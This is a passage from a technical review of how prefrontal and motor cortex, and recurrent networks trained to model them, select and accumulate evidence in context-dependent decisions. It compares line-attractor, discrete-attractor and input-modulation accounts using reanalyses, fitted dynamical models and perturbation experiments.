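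In the other two explanations, irrelevant evidence enters the prefrontal cortex, but the angle between the input and the choice axis changes with context. In one, the motion input points along the choice axis in the motion context and at right angles to it in the colour context. In the other, the input keeps its direction and the choice axis turns. Mante and colleagues simulated both and analysed the simulated activity in the same way as the recordings. The units' choice coefficients in the two contexts had a correlation of 0.93 in simulations with a fixed choice axis and −0.01 when the axis turned. The recordings showed little change in the direction of either the input or the choice axis, so in monkey A the overlap between an input and the choice axis could not determine how strongly the input affected the choice. The selection vector in the trained network explains how an input's effect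 can change without a change in this overlap.

The argument is strong against complete filtering and large rotations, but weaker against partial versions of either. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* accepts that these recordings are incompatible with blocking irrelevant evidence before it reaches decision-making regions, but considers them compatible with input modulation. Langdon and Engel's latent circuit also revealed more suppression in the same recordings, along different axes. Mante and colleagues looked further upstream, in the middle temporal area, which processes visual motion, and report that firing rates there did not change consistently with context. They recorded this area only in monkey A and do not show the data.

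### Where the cortex and the network differ

In the monkeys, signals along the motion and colour axes faded while the dots were still visible, and the trajectories curved back to the choice axis before the stimulus ended. In the network, the trajectories stayed displaced from the choice axis until the evidence stopped. Mante and colleagues suggest that the brain weakens the sensory inputs to the prefrontal cortex once it has reached a decision. The network could not do this because its evidence inputs kept the same average strength until the stimulus ended.

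The cortical trajectories were also asymmetric. In both monkeys, activity tended to drift towards choice 1, the target in the region to which the recorded neurons responded best. Mante and colleagues interpret this drift as an urgency signal. Their urgency variant matches the recordings better in this respect but lacks the approximate line attractor for which the study is best known.

Monkey F's colour signal is a more serious exception. The choice and colour coefficients of its units had a correlation of 0.85, whereas no pair of variables in monkey A had a correlation above 0.26. With so much overlap, making the axes perpendicular leaves little activity on the colour axis. Early selection predicts a colour signal that resembles a choice signal, but it does not predict the weak colour signal that also appeared along the separate colour axis in both contexts. Mante and colleagues could neither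 accept nor reject early selection for colour in this animal. The evidence for late selection therefore comes from motion in both monkeys and colour in monkey A only.

### More than one dimension per variable

Targeted dimensionality reduction gives each variable a single axis, so a signal such as motion appears to fade when it rotates away from its axis, even if its size stays constant.

| Rotation | Along the original axis | Along the second axis | Total size |
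|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An analyst who plotted only the original axis would conclude that the signal had disappeared by 90°.

Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, reanalysed the same recordings with a method that allows several dimensions per variable. They model the activity on one trial as

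Y = x₁W₁S₁ + … + x_P W_P S_P + noise,

where Y is a matrix with one row per unit and one column per time bin. The number x_p is the value of variable p on that trial, such as its motion coherence. The columns of W_p are patterns across the units, and the rows of S_p are the time courses of those patterns. With one pattern, a signal can grow and shrink but always involves the units in the same proportions. With two or more, the proportions can change during the trial.

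The variables were motion, colour, context and choice, along with the absolute strengths of motion and colour. Aoi and colleagues included the absolute strengths because some units responded more strongly to evidence in one direction than to equally strong evidence in the other. Another term captured changes in firing common to all trials.

A search from Aoi and Pillow's *Model-based targeted dimensionality reduction for neuronal population data* sets the number of patterns for each variable. It starts with one pattern per variable. At each step, it tries adding one to each variable in turn and keeps the addition that most improves the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. It stops when no addition improves the score. With 15 time bins and six variables, testing every combination would require about 11 million models (15⁶), while this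 search needs dozens. The method estimates each unit's weights from the trials that include that unit, so it does not need simultaneous recordings. It also gives each unit its own noise level.

Every variable needed at least two dimensions, and at least three in monkey A. The motion and colour signals persisted throughout the stimulus by moving into dimensions that the original axes did not include. The trained network's motion signal also persists, but along a fixed direction. Weaker input after the decision is therefore not enough to explain the difference between the network and the cortex.

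To test a similar possibility, Mante and colleagues estimated new motion, colour and context axes at each moment. These captured about as much variance as the fixed axes, with about the same time course. The late signals may be too small to add much to the total variance but still reliable enough for a model that accounts for each unit's noise to detect. Applying both methods to the same held-out trials at each time point, and reporting the size of the signal as well as its share of the variance, would help to settle this.

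### A straight phase followed by rotation

To find when the signals change direction, Aoi and colleagues developed sequential principal component analysis. It finds the single direction that best fits a trajectory up to a given time and measures the share of variance that direction explains. This share rises or stays high while the trajectory is straight and starts to fall when it turns. For example, a path through (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) lies entirely along one direction. If it then turns to (3, 1) and (3, 2), the best single direction explains about 97.5% and then 94% of the squared distance from the origin. The method takes the peak in explained variance as the end of the first phase, removes that direction from the data, and repeats the procedure to find the next.

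Nearly every signal first moved outward along one axis and then started to rotate, with rotation dominating from roughly 200 to 400 ms after the dots appeared. The early axes for motion and colour correlated well with those from the original analysis, so targeted dimensionality reduction had mostly captured the first phase. To test whether the later movement was rotation, Aoi and colleagues compared the angles it covered with those in artificial data that had the same means and covariances but no other structure. The signals for motion, colour, choice and context rotated more consistently than the artificial data, although the evidence for colour in monkey F was weaker. The signals for the absolute strengths of motion and colour did not rotate significantly.

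Decoding accuracy for the variables plateaued at about the time the straight phase ended. In monkey A, motion was decodable within about 150 ms and colour within about 200 ms. Choice was decodable with over 95% accuracy by 300 to 350 ms, less than halfway through the 750 ms stimulus, and the results for choice were similar in monkey F. Aoi and colleagues suggest that the animals had usually decided by then and that the change from straight movement to rotation may mark their commitment. If they are right, the animals accumulated little evidence in the second half of the stimulus, and averages over the whole period mix forming a decision with maintaining it or preparing the saccade.

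The decoding results are less clear about whether the choice signal contains graded evidence. The model codes choice as either +1 or −1, so it may assign the graded part of the accumulated evidence to the motion and colour terms. This could explain why the choice signal had about the same strength at every coherence, even if the neurons kept a running sum. Aoi and colleagues also decoded artificial trials, assembled by combining units from different sessions. These trials contain no noise shared between neurons, and shared noise could make decoding from a real population slower or less accurate.

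Error trials partly indicate whether mistakes come from the rule or from the evidence. On monkey A's errors with the weakest stimuli, the decoded context was usually correct but the decoded relevant evidence had the wrong sign on average, so the animal seems to have applied the right rule to a misperceived stimulus. In monkey F, the decoded evidence was close to zero and the choice signal sometimes appeared before the stimulus could have affected it, which suggests that this animal sometimes guessed.

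### What a choice axis can miss

Decoding the monkeys' choices from the early axis alone was almost as accurate as decoding them from all the choice dimensions. Aoi and colleagues therefore could not explain what the later dimensions contribute, though these dimensions may help to prepare the saccade or preserve information during the delay.

Langdon and Engel showed that an axis can carry accurate information about motion but have little influence on choices. In *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification*, Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues (2025) report a similar result for a choice axis in another species and task. They fitted a recurrent network to 7,884 neurons in the motor cortex of mice that had to remember a sound before licking left or right. Pushing the network's state along the choice axis early in the delay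 had little effect on the final choice, because the state returned to its original path. Pushing it along certain other dimensions, each with only 1 to 4% of the variance and little relation to choice, often reversed the decision. They perturbed the fitted network rather than the mice, but report that the results agree with experiments that stimulated neurons in mice.

Rotation does not rule out a trained network as a model of the prefrontal cortex. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* (Zhang, Liu and Chen, 2021) reports rotation in networks trained on a context-dependent task with a delay of several seconds. The rotation in the recordings is a problem for the network that Mante and colleagues trained. Its dynamics are consistent with the early phase but, according to Aoi and colleagues, do not readily explain the later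 one.

### What similar trajectories can establish

The four shared features make the selection-vector mechanism a serious candidate for the prefrontal cortex, because they show that a network using it produces population activity broadly like the monkeys'. Other mechanisms could also produce these features, since different dynamics can generate the same trajectory if they receive different inputs.

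For any smooth trajectory x(t) and any recurrent dynamics F, the input

u(t) = dx/dt − F(x)

reproduces the trajectory exactly. Suppose activity along the choice axis rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 750 ms. A perfect integrator does this if its input is constant. A leaky system with a time constant of 100 ms follows the same path if its input grows about 8.5-fold during the stimulus. The integrator has a line of fixed points, while the leaky system has only one. If both inputs then stop, the integrator stays at 1 and the leaky system falls to 0.37 within 100 ms.

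The choice signal in the monkeys continued after the dots disappeared, which counts against the leaky system unless another brain area kept sending it input. The recordings do not include all the inputs to the frontal eye field, so they cannot rule this out. It is also unclear how the monkeys selected the relevant evidence. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* describes the original match as only qualitative and finds that models with context-dependent inputs reproduce the recorded trajectories about as well as models with context-dependent recurrent dynamics.

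Mante and colleagues calculated the fixed points in the trained network and did not observe them in the cortex. The calculation requires the velocity at any chosen state with the inputs held constant, but the recordings contain only the states that the monkeys' neural activity passed through while the inputs changed. A slow stretch in an average trajectory could be a fixed point, a temporary balance between input and decay, or a result of averaging trials in which activity changed quickly at different times.

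The selection vector is even harder to infer from trajectories, because it also depends on how activity responds when pushed in directions it rarely takes on its own.

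## Estimating decision dynamics directly from neural recordings

Researchers can estimate how prefrontal activity would respond to a perturbation by fitting a dynamical model to neural recordings. They adjust the parameters of this data-constrained model until it reproduces the activity of the recorded neurons. Its fixed points and eigenvectors are then estimates for the brain itself, provided no other dynamics would have reproduced the recordings equally well. The fixed points of a network trained on the task, by contrast, apply to the brain only as far as the network resembles it.

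That condition is hard to meet. Many weight matrices can reproduce the same sample of activity, as Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026) point out in *JEDI*, so a good fit to the activity does not by itself show that the dynamics are right. They tested their own fitting method on simulated networks whose dynamics they knew. When they restricted the fitted weights to a low rank, the eigenvalues tracked the frequency of the oscillating inputs that drove the network, and in a memory task the fitted fixed points closely matched the true ones. Without the restriction, the eigenvalues did not track the input frequency, although unrestricted weights had reproduced the activity well in a related test.

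Some models avoid this ambiguity by assuming the mechanism. DePasquale, Brody and colleagues (2024), in *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions*, fitted an accumulator model to rats' choices and the spikes of neurons in three brain regions at once. Such a model can measure how well a region accumulates evidence, but it is less suited to revealing that the region does something else.

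### Linear models of the monkey recordings

In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani fitted linear models to the recordings from Mante and colleagues' experiment. Their model is

x(t + 1) = A x(t) + B_m u_m(t) + B_c u_c(t)

y(t) = C x(t).

Here y contains the units' average responses and x contains a much smaller number of hidden variables. The matrix A describes the recurrent dynamics, so it corresponds to the Jacobian in a network that updates in discrete steps. The vectors u_m and u_c are the motion and colour inputs, and B_m and B_c set the directions in which these inputs push the state.

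Nobody had recorded the inputs, so the fitting procedure had to estimate them too. Because unrestricted inputs can reproduce any trajectory, the procedure penalised strong ones. It also used the same motion input for all displays with the same motion coherence, whatever their colour. The researchers could therefore leave out one of the 36 combinations of motion and colour, fit the model to the rest, and check its prediction for the missing one. They compared four versions of the model, which differed in what the context could change.

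| Allowed to change with context | Prediction of left-out conditions |
|---|---|
| recurrent dynamics A | good |
| input directions and strengths B | about equally good |
| both A and B | no better |
| only the state at the start of the trial | much worse |

The best models had three input dimensions for each feature and between 13 and 18 hidden variables. Models with one-dimensional inputs, like those of the trained network, fitted worse. Most of the input lay in a plane, with one direction for signed coherence and another for its magnitude.

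In monkey A, these models captured 27% of the variance. This is better than it sounds, because the researchers did not smooth the averages and kept neurons that fired less than once per second. They also fitted a more flexible model, tensor factor regression, in which an input at one moment can affect activity at any other moment in any way, but it had little or no advantage. Both kinds of model add the separate effects of motion and colour, so the comparison is a weak test for dynamics in which the effect of one input depends on the other, as it would near a decision bound. A linear model also cannot contain two choice attractors with a saddle between them, so its good fit to averages is not evidence against such attractors on single trials.

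### Modest changes in the inputs can be enough

The version with fixed recurrent dynamics is surprising because the original analysis had seemed to make context-dependent inputs unlikely. It needed only modest changes in the inputs between contexts. From 200 ms onwards, the motion input was on average 38% weaker when motion was irrelevant, and the colour input was 22% weaker when colour was irrelevant. The coherence directions of the two inputs also rotated between contexts, by 33° for motion and 25° for colour.

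A small rotation can have a large effect on the choice. Suppose the selection vector and the input both have length 1 and are 60° apart. The input then moves the state by cos 60° = 0.5 along the choice axis. Turning the input 30° further from the selection vector reduces this movement to zero, although the input is just as strong and points mostly the same way. Plots of the average trajectories would barely show such a change.

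Soldado-Magraner and colleagues note that the required weakening is within the range of some attentional effects in sensory areas, though estimates of the size of these effects vary across studies. The weakening is harder to reconcile with Mante and colleagues' report that firing rates in the middle temporal area did not change consistently with context. It would then have to occur between that area and the recorded neurons, or in another pathway. Nonlinear dynamics within the prefrontal cortex could also produce it, in which case the change of input in the model would actually reflect recurrent processing.

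When context changes the recurrent dynamics instead, the fitted model works more like the trained network. Its left eigenvectors rotate between contexts, and it strongly amplifies some perturbations before they decay. The amplification occurs when the left and right eigenvectors point in very different directions. The fixed-dynamics version shows little amplification.

To test whether the method could identify a known mechanism, the researchers applied it to simulated activity from a trained network whose inputs did not depend on context. The version with context-dependent inputs fitted this activity just as well as the correct version, but it needed many more hidden variables and extreme amplification, which might have been a warning. Neither version showed these signs when fitted to the monkey recordings, so it remains unclear which one is correct for them.

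### Time constants and two phases of accumulation

The slowest mode had an eigenvalue of about 0.98 when the recurrent dynamics were fixed. When they could change, it was 0.96 in the motion context and 0.99 in the colour context. With steps of 50 ms, these values correspond to time constants of 2.5, 1.2 and 5 s, all longer than the 750 ms stimulus. The eigenvalues varied between fits with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.03, so the fits support a long memory but do not establish a nearly perfect one. Differences this small have a large effect, since an eigenvalue of 0.96 preserves 54% of the earliest evidence to the end of the stimulus and 0.99 preserves 86%.

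The other eigenvalues look less like those of a line attractor. A line attractor has a single slow mode, but between 35% and 55% of the fitted modes had time constants above 224 ms. A linear fit to a curved line attractor can also produce several slow modes, so Soldado-Magraner and colleagues ran the same analysis on the trained network. Only 20 to 22% of its modes were slow, so curvature alone probably does not explain the result in the cortex.

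The relevant evidence mostly entered modes that had time constants of 140 to 224 ms and rotated at more than one cycle per second. These modes carried the choice signal until about 350 ms, when it moved into modes with time constants above 475 ms and little rotation. The direction of this later signal was within 18° of Mante and colleagues' choice axis. Simulated activity from the trained network did not show these two phases.

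Aoi and colleagues had found straight movement first and rotation later in the same recordings, but the linear fits put most of the rotating recurrent dynamics in the early phase. The two results are compatible because the path depends on both inputs and recurrent dynamics, so a rotating system can follow a straight path for a while if its input compensates. In monkey F, the evidence for two phases was weaker or absent, although the fitted mechanisms for motion were similar. On balance, the linear models suggest that the dynamics change during the trial and end with slow movement along a direction much like the original line.

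### A grid of fixed points

The preprint *Recurrent dynamics of prefrontal cortex during context-dependent decision-making* (2020) describes a nonlinear, structured recurrent network trained to reproduce both the monkeys' choices and their prefrontal responses. Each model neuron corresponds to one recorded neuron, and noise in the sensory input limits performance as it does in the animals. The network preserved both relevant and irrelevant stimulus information. Its fixed points formed a grid across stimulus conditions, whereas those in Mante and colleagues' network formed a line.

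A grid of this kind does not necessarily replace the line, because fixed points depend on the inputs the analyst holds constant. Consider two leaky variables, one driven by motion strength m and the other by colour strength c:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + m  and  dx₂/dt = −x₂ + c.

For each stimulus, the fixed point is at (m, c), so six motion strengths and six colour strengths give a grid of 36 fixed points. When the evidence is off, the only fixed point is at the origin, so the system cannot hold a running sum. A perfect integrator has no fixed point while relevant evidence is on, because the sum keeps growing.

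If the grid of fixed points in the fitted network was found with the stimulus held constant, activity would eventually settle at a different place for each stimulus. This favours leak or saturation over endless accumulation, but it is weak evidence about what happens after the stimulus stops. Tolmachev and Engel's tanh networks also had a sheet of fixed points when the search included the evidence input. Repeating the search in the fitted network with only the context cue on would show whether a line, a few separate attractors or a single resting state remains.

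### Separating recurrent dynamics from inputs with residuals

Average trajectories mix the effects of inputs with those of recurrent connections. Galgali, Sahani and Mante, in *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation* (2023), used the differences between trials to separate them. Suppose one variable follows

x(t + 1) = λ x(t) + u(t) + noise,

where the input u(t) is the same on every trial of a given condition. The average over those trials contains the same input. Subtracting it from a single trial leaves a residual δ, which obeys

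δ(t + 1) = λ δ(t) + noise.

Subtracting the average across trials removes the input they share, so the remaining residuals can be used to estimate λ, the factor by which a residual grows or shrinks from one time bin to the next. If trials that are 0.40 above the average in one bin are typically 0.36 above it in the next, λ is 0.9. Residuals persist along a line attractor, shrink near an isolated attractor, and grow along the unstable direction of a saddle.

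Recording noise makes the simple estimate too low, because a unit that happens to fire a few extra spikes in one bin will usually not repeat them in the next. The researchers therefore first predicted each residual from earlier bins, which removes most of that noise, and then estimated the dynamics from the predictions. They let the dynamics change over the trial and differ between choices.

Galgali and colleagues applied this method to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two macaques that judged the direction of moving dots and answered with a saccade. The data came from 164 experiments in one animal and 80 in the other, and were divided into 45 ms bins. The residuals occupied about eight dimensions. The estimated dynamics changed over the trial but remained stable throughout, so displacements decayed instead of growing. The decay became faster around the saccade. Average activity rotated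 strongly at that time, but the residuals showed no matching recurrent rotation, so they attribute the rotation to input from other areas.

This is evidence against a strongly unstable saddle within the recorded area during the decision. It is compatible with a leaky line attractor or with activity that has already entered the basin of one choice. The method cannot easily distinguish these two because subtracting the average removes any drift common to all trials, and the fixed points cannot be located without knowing the inputs.

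### How unrecorded activity imitates an attractor

The subtraction removes only what the input has in common across trials. If the input itself fluctuates slowly from trial to trial, its memory can appear to belong to the recorded area. Let an unrecorded area e send input to a recorded area x, with no connection in the other direction:

e(t + 1) = a e(t) + noise  and  x(t + 1) = b x(t) + e(t).

Once the activity has reached a steady level of variability, the residuals of x give an apparent eigenvalue of

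(a + b) / (1 + ab).

The table shows the result for bins of 50 ms.

| Unrecorded area, a | Recorded area, b | Apparent eigenvalue | Apparent time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.22 s |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.22 s |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.976 | 2.0 s |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.994 | 9.0 s |

In the second row, the recorded area has no memory of its own. In the third, activity in each area decays with a time constant of 0.22 s, but together the areas look like an integrator with a time constant of 2 s. An analyst who saw only x would probably report an approximate line attractor where there is none. The error makes stable dynamics look slower, so it cannot explain why the residuals in the macaques decayed. Galgali and colleagues show that the same error can make stable dynamics look unstable for a short time after such an input begins.

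Perturbing the recorded area would reveal the mistake. In the third row, a displacement of x decays to 11% of its initial size within 500 ms because it does not affect e, whereas the fitted integrator predicts that 78% would remain.

Unrecorded neurons within the same area can cause a similar error. Suppose 15 groups of neurons form a chain, each with a time constant of 100 ms and each driving the next at a strength equal to its own activity. A pulse to the first group travels down the chain and fades. If the electrodes sample only a few neurons that receive the summed activity of all 15 groups, the input to those neurons is still at 99% of its starting value after 750 ms, even though the system has no slow mode and its only fixed point is at rest. The sum drops to 47% after 1.5 s and to less than 1% after 3 s, so a longer delay would reveal the decay. Recording the groups individually would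 show activity moving from one to the next.

### A change of regime in rats

Recording many neurons at once lets researchers estimate dynamics from single trials. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, recorded from 12 rats. The probes covered six regions of the frontal cortex and striatum and picked up about 318 neurons per probe in a session. The rats heard clicks on the left and right and turned towards the side with more clicks. The task had no context cue, so it tests theories of accumulation more than theories of selection.

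The researchers modelled the spikes as the output of a small set of hidden variables z that follow

dz/dt = F(z, u) + noise,

where u marks the clicks. A neural network learned the function F without any requirement that it contain a line or an attractor. Its value without clicks, F(z, 0), gives the autonomous dynamics, and F(z, u) − F(z, 0) gives the effect of a click at that state. The random timing of the clicks is what makes the separation possible, because it provides many moments with a click and many without one. Two hidden variables were enough to describe the data well.

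At first, the clicks drove most of the change in the neural state. The autonomous dynamics were slow in both dimensions, whereas a line attractor would pull the state back quickly in one of them. Later in the trial, the autonomous dynamics became stronger than the input, and the state turned sharply in a direction largely at right angles to the first. This pattern was consistent across the 27 sessions with enough neurons and trials.

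Luo and colleagues also fitted a restricted version of F that could express three established theories: a line attractor aligned with the evidence, a line attractor not aligned with it (as in Mante and colleagues' network), and two choice attractors. The unrestricted version predicted the responses significantly better. But the restricted version builds its line attractors from a linear system with one zero eigenvalue, so the result is stronger evidence against a straight line than against curved slow manifolds in general.

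They interpret the turn as the moment when the rat commits to a choice. They used a simplified model to estimate the time of commitment on each trial, and these times varied widely relative to both the start of the stimulus and the response. If the interpretation is right, only clicks before this time should affect the choice. The rats' behaviour matched this prediction. This match is the strongest evidence in the study, because the times came from neural activity, while the test was of how the clicks affected the rats' choices.

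"Autonomous" dynamics here include everything that the clicks do not directly cause, including the effects of signals from unrecorded areas. The late regime could therefore reflect attractors in the frontal cortex, in a loop through several regions, or in an area that sends the frontal cortex a command. The study's evidence clearly supports a change of regime, but where the late dynamics arise is less certain.

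### Discrete attractors in monkeys

Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, came to a simpler description in another area. Two monkeys looked at a static checkerboard of red and green squares and touched the target that matched the more common colour, whenever they were ready. The researchers recorded from the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps prepare arm movements, and described activity on each trial with a single variable x:

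dx/dt = −D dΦ/dx + noise.

The variable x tends to move toward lower values of the potential Φ, and D sets the size of the noise. Each neuron has its own tuning curve, which gives its firing rate at every value of x. The fitting procedure allowed any smooth shape for the potential and the tuning curves.

Individual fits succeeded for 117 of 128 neurons in one monkey and 67 of 88 in the other. The landscapes were very similar across neurons, with average correlations of 0.86 and 0.88, even when the neurons' average responses looked different. Each landscape had a nearly straight slope towards the correct choice and a single barrier on the way to the wrong one. Trials started near the top of the slope. The models explained a median of 28% and 20% of the variation in spike times, close to the most that any prediction of firing rates could explain.

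The barrier is the important part. A perfect line attractor with constant evidence c has the landscape −cx, which slopes towards the correct choice and has no barrier anywhere. For the bistable well discussed earlier, with D = 1, the landscape is

Φ(x) = 0.15x⁴ − x² − cx.

At x = 0, the slope towards the correct choice is c. The barrier towards the wrong choice, measured from x = 0, is 0.0025 high at c = 0.1 and 0.26 high at c = 1. Stronger evidence therefore makes the slope steeper and the barrier higher. Genkin and colleagues found a steeper slope and a higher barrier for easy stimuli than for hard ones, and conclude that the decision uses an attractor mechanism.

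The stimulus was static, with no equivalent of the silence between clicks, so the landscape combines the steady input with the recurrent dynamics. A feedback signal from another area could also contribute to the barrier.

It is harder to judge whether one variable is enough. Genkin and colleagues argue that methods which assume a monotonic relation between firing rates and hidden variables need extra dimensions to capture curved tuning. For example, if two neurons fire at rates x and x², the path runs through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4) as x grows, so it turns even though only one variable changes. Part of the turn in the rats could come from tuning like this, since Luo and colleagues' model uses a monotonic relation. Unlike curved tuning, a barrier can explain why clicks lose their influence after the estimated commitment, because a state that has crossed it rarely returns. Fitting both models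 to the same neurons and comparing their predictions for late clicks would show how much the two accounts differ.

### Pushing the brain's activity directly

All these models infer dynamics from activity that the brain produced by itself. An experimenter who perturbs the activity and then stops can observe its velocity at states the animal would otherwise rarely visit. Inagaki and colleagues (2019) did this in mice, as the review *Embodied sensorimotor control* describes. The mice waited through a delay before licking left or right, and the researchers used light to perturb neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex, an area that helps plan licking.

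After the perturbation, activity either returned quickly to the path for the original choice or switched to the path for the other one. On a line attractor it would have stayed at an intermediate position, so this result favours discrete attractors. Recovery could also occur in a leaky area that follows a command from elsewhere, but switching is harder to explain that way unless the perturbation also changed the command. The review suggests that an external drive shapes the attractors, because activity ramps up during the delay. The experiment concerns how a mouse holds a choice it has already made, so a line attractor could still operate earlier, while evidence arrives.

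The effect of a push also depends on its direction. In the network that Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues fitted to the same brain area, pushes along the choice axis had little effect on the final choice. An experiment that tests only that axis could therefore make the decision look more robust than it is.

Perturbation experiments can also support the existence of a line attractor. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) studied one in the hypothalamus of male mice, where activity tracks a state associated with aggression. They write that direct evidence in mammals has been hard to obtain mainly because it is difficult to perturb specific neurons within the group that forms the attractor. Their experiments overcame this difficulty, and they report causal evidence for the attractor. The result does not transfer to decisions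 in the prefrontal cortex, but it shows that such an experiment is possible.

### Experiments that would separate the candidates

In an evidence-accumulation task, the most informative experiment would perturb activity at several times during and after the stimulus, both along the choice axis and orthogonal to it, because the main candidate models of the dynamics predict different results.

| Candidate | Small push along the choice axis | Small push to the side |
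|---|---|---|
| Line attractor | the displacement lasts | decays quickly |
| Discrete attractors | grows near the boundary; decays near either choice | decays |
| Change of regime, as in the rats | lasts early; strong autonomous dynamics take over later | lasts early; strong autonomous dynamics take over later |
| Leaky area driven from upstream | decays at all times | decays at all times |

The perturbations need to be small, because a large one could move the neural state into another basin of attraction or out of the range where a line attractor exists. Their effects also need to be compared with unperturbed trials at the same stage of the decision. Simultaneous recordings from the areas that supply the evidence would show whether the state returns after a perturbation because of local dynamics or outside input.

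Separating the two explanations of context-dependent selection requires perturbing neural activity in both contexts. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues simulated this by displacing activity along each of the 20 directions with the most variance, 100 ms after the dots appeared. If context changes the recurrent dynamics, several of these displacements should grow strongly before they decay, whereas if it changes only the inputs, they should all decay from the start. When both changed, the simulated growth was intermediate, so the size of the effect could indicate how much each mechanism contributes. The difference was much clearer in the activity as a whole than along the choice axis, so the experiment needs recordings from many neurons at once. Briefly setting the motion or colour coherence to zero would be easier, but in the simulations it barely distinguished the models.

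## Testing whether a decision policy is a stable structure or a momentary state

In a trained network, an experimenter can set every unit's activation, hold any input constant and change any single weight, which is very hard to do in a brain. These interventions help to determine whether something in the network belongs to its decision policy or only to the current trial. A list of fixed points is not enough for this, because the state's position on the line attractor varies between trials with the same cue, while the attractor stays the same.

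### Four things that determine a choice

The weights encode every policy the network can follow, and the context input selects one. Together they determine the dynamics (the fixed points, Jacobians and selection vectors), which turn evidence into a choice. The network's current state stores the evidence accumulated so far in the trial.

A decision policy and a momentary state are better distinguished by their effect on later evidence than by how long they last. The policy determines how much each piece of evidence counts, while a position on a line attractor is the total to which the evidence adds. Duration gives the wrong answer for such a position. On a perfect line, a state at (3, 0) stays there for as long as the cue is on and no evidence arrives, but it is still the record of a single trial, and the next trial may leave the state at (−15, 0) under the same policy.

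### One test for each

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the line has direction r = (1, 0), and the selection vector in the motion context is s = (1, 1). A unit of motion evidence moves the state 2 units along the line, and a unit of colour evidence leaves no lasting displacement. If the motion evidence on one trial adds up to −0.2 and the colour evidence to +0.8, the state ends at −0.4, and the network correctly makes the negative choice. The table shows how four interventions, made before the evidence arrives, change this result.

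| Intervention | End of this trial | Same evidence on the next trial, after a reset of the state |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Push of (0.5, −0.5) | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Push of (0.5, 0) | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Switch to the colour cue | +1.6 | −0.4 if the motion cue returns |
| Weight change that turns s to (1, 0.5) | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The push of (0.5, −0.5) first moves the state half a unit along the line, but its dot product with s is 0, so the state moves back and the push has no lasting effect. The push of (0.5, 0) has a dot product of 0.5 and reverses the choice on this trial only. With the colour cue on, s becomes (1, −1), so only colour evidence counts. The weight change halves one entry of the Jacobian, so a unit of motion evidence counts for 1.5 and a unit of colour evidence for 0.5, on this trial and later ones.

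The push along the line and the weight change both end this trial at +0.1, with the same wrong choice. Varying the evidence distinguishes them, because the push adds a fixed amount regardless of the evidence, while the weight change alters how much the evidence affects the result. Without any colour evidence, the pushed network still ends at +0.1, but the network with changed weights ends at −0.3. Resetting the state also distinguishes them, because it removes the effect of the push but not that of the weight change.

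The weights and constant inputs determine the network's dynamics, so an experimenter can't change the dynamics without changing the weights or those inputs. To test whether a cue changes the dynamics, the experimenter can start the network from the same state under each cue and apply the same pulse. If the state settles in different places, the cue must have changed the dynamics.

Two effects complicate these tests in real networks. The push of (0.5, −0.5) is harmless under the motion cue, but under the colour cue it moves the state a full unit along the line. If the fast mode decays with a time constant of 10 ms and the cue switches from motion to colour 10 ms after the push, the remaining 37% of the displacement becomes a lasting error of 0.37. The motion cue therefore has to stay on until the state has settled. A large push can also move the state to one of the choice points, where later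 evidence has no lasting effect. Until the experimenter resets the state, the network then appears to have a new policy of ignoring the evidence.

Animal experiments offer a rough counterpart to the push along the line. *Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision axis* concerns two pathways through the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex. Its behavioural model has separate weights for the evidence and for the laser that inhibits a pathway, so it in effect treats the laser as a push within each trial. To detect a change in how much the evidence counts, the model would need an extra term for the product of laser and evidence.

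### A rule kept across a delay

Context input and state can be separated only if the context cue stays on throughout the stimulus. If the cue ends before the evidence begins, as in Langdon and Engel's networks, trials in the two contexts have the same weights and the same constant inputs when the evidence arrives. Only the state can differ, so it must encode the current rule as well as the evidence.

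A system with two variables can do both. Let c carry the rule and y the running total, with motion evidence m and colour evidence n:

dc/dt = −c + tanh(2c)  and  dy/dt = ½(1 + c)m + ½(1 − c)n.

The variable c has attractors at about +0.96 and −0.96, and a brief cue can push it towards either. At +0.96, motion evidence has a weight of 0.98 and colour evidence a weight of 0.02. At −0.96, these weights are swapped. Without evidence, y can rest at any value, so the system has two line attractors under identical inputs, one for each rule.

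The state includes both y and c, but only c stores the rule. A push on c therefore changes how later evidence is weighted, whereas a push on y changes only the total. If a push moves c from its attractor at 0.96 to 0.3, c returns, but colour evidence has a weight of up to 0.35 until it does. If the push moves c to −0.3, c continues to −0.96 and the system follows the other rule from then on.

Zhang, Liu and Chen trained networks on a version of the context task with a 400 ms cue and an 800 ms delay before the evidence. (The delay is "seconds-long" in the paper's abstract but 800 ms in its methods.) Each network had 256 units with a time constant of 20 ms, simulated in steps of 20 ms. Because the step equals the time constant, each update replaces a unit's old activation completely, so only the recurrent connections could carry the rule across the 40 steps of the delay. Every unit started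 training with a connection to itself of strength 1, which probably made it easier to learn to retain information.

The difference in activity between the two contexts grew during the cue and was largest when the cue ended. It then shrank during the delay but levelled off above zero. Overall activity fell to a low level. Units peaked at different times, and connections from earlier-peaking units to later-peaking ones were stronger than those in the reverse direction. The network therefore retained the rule even though individual units did not hold steady activity.

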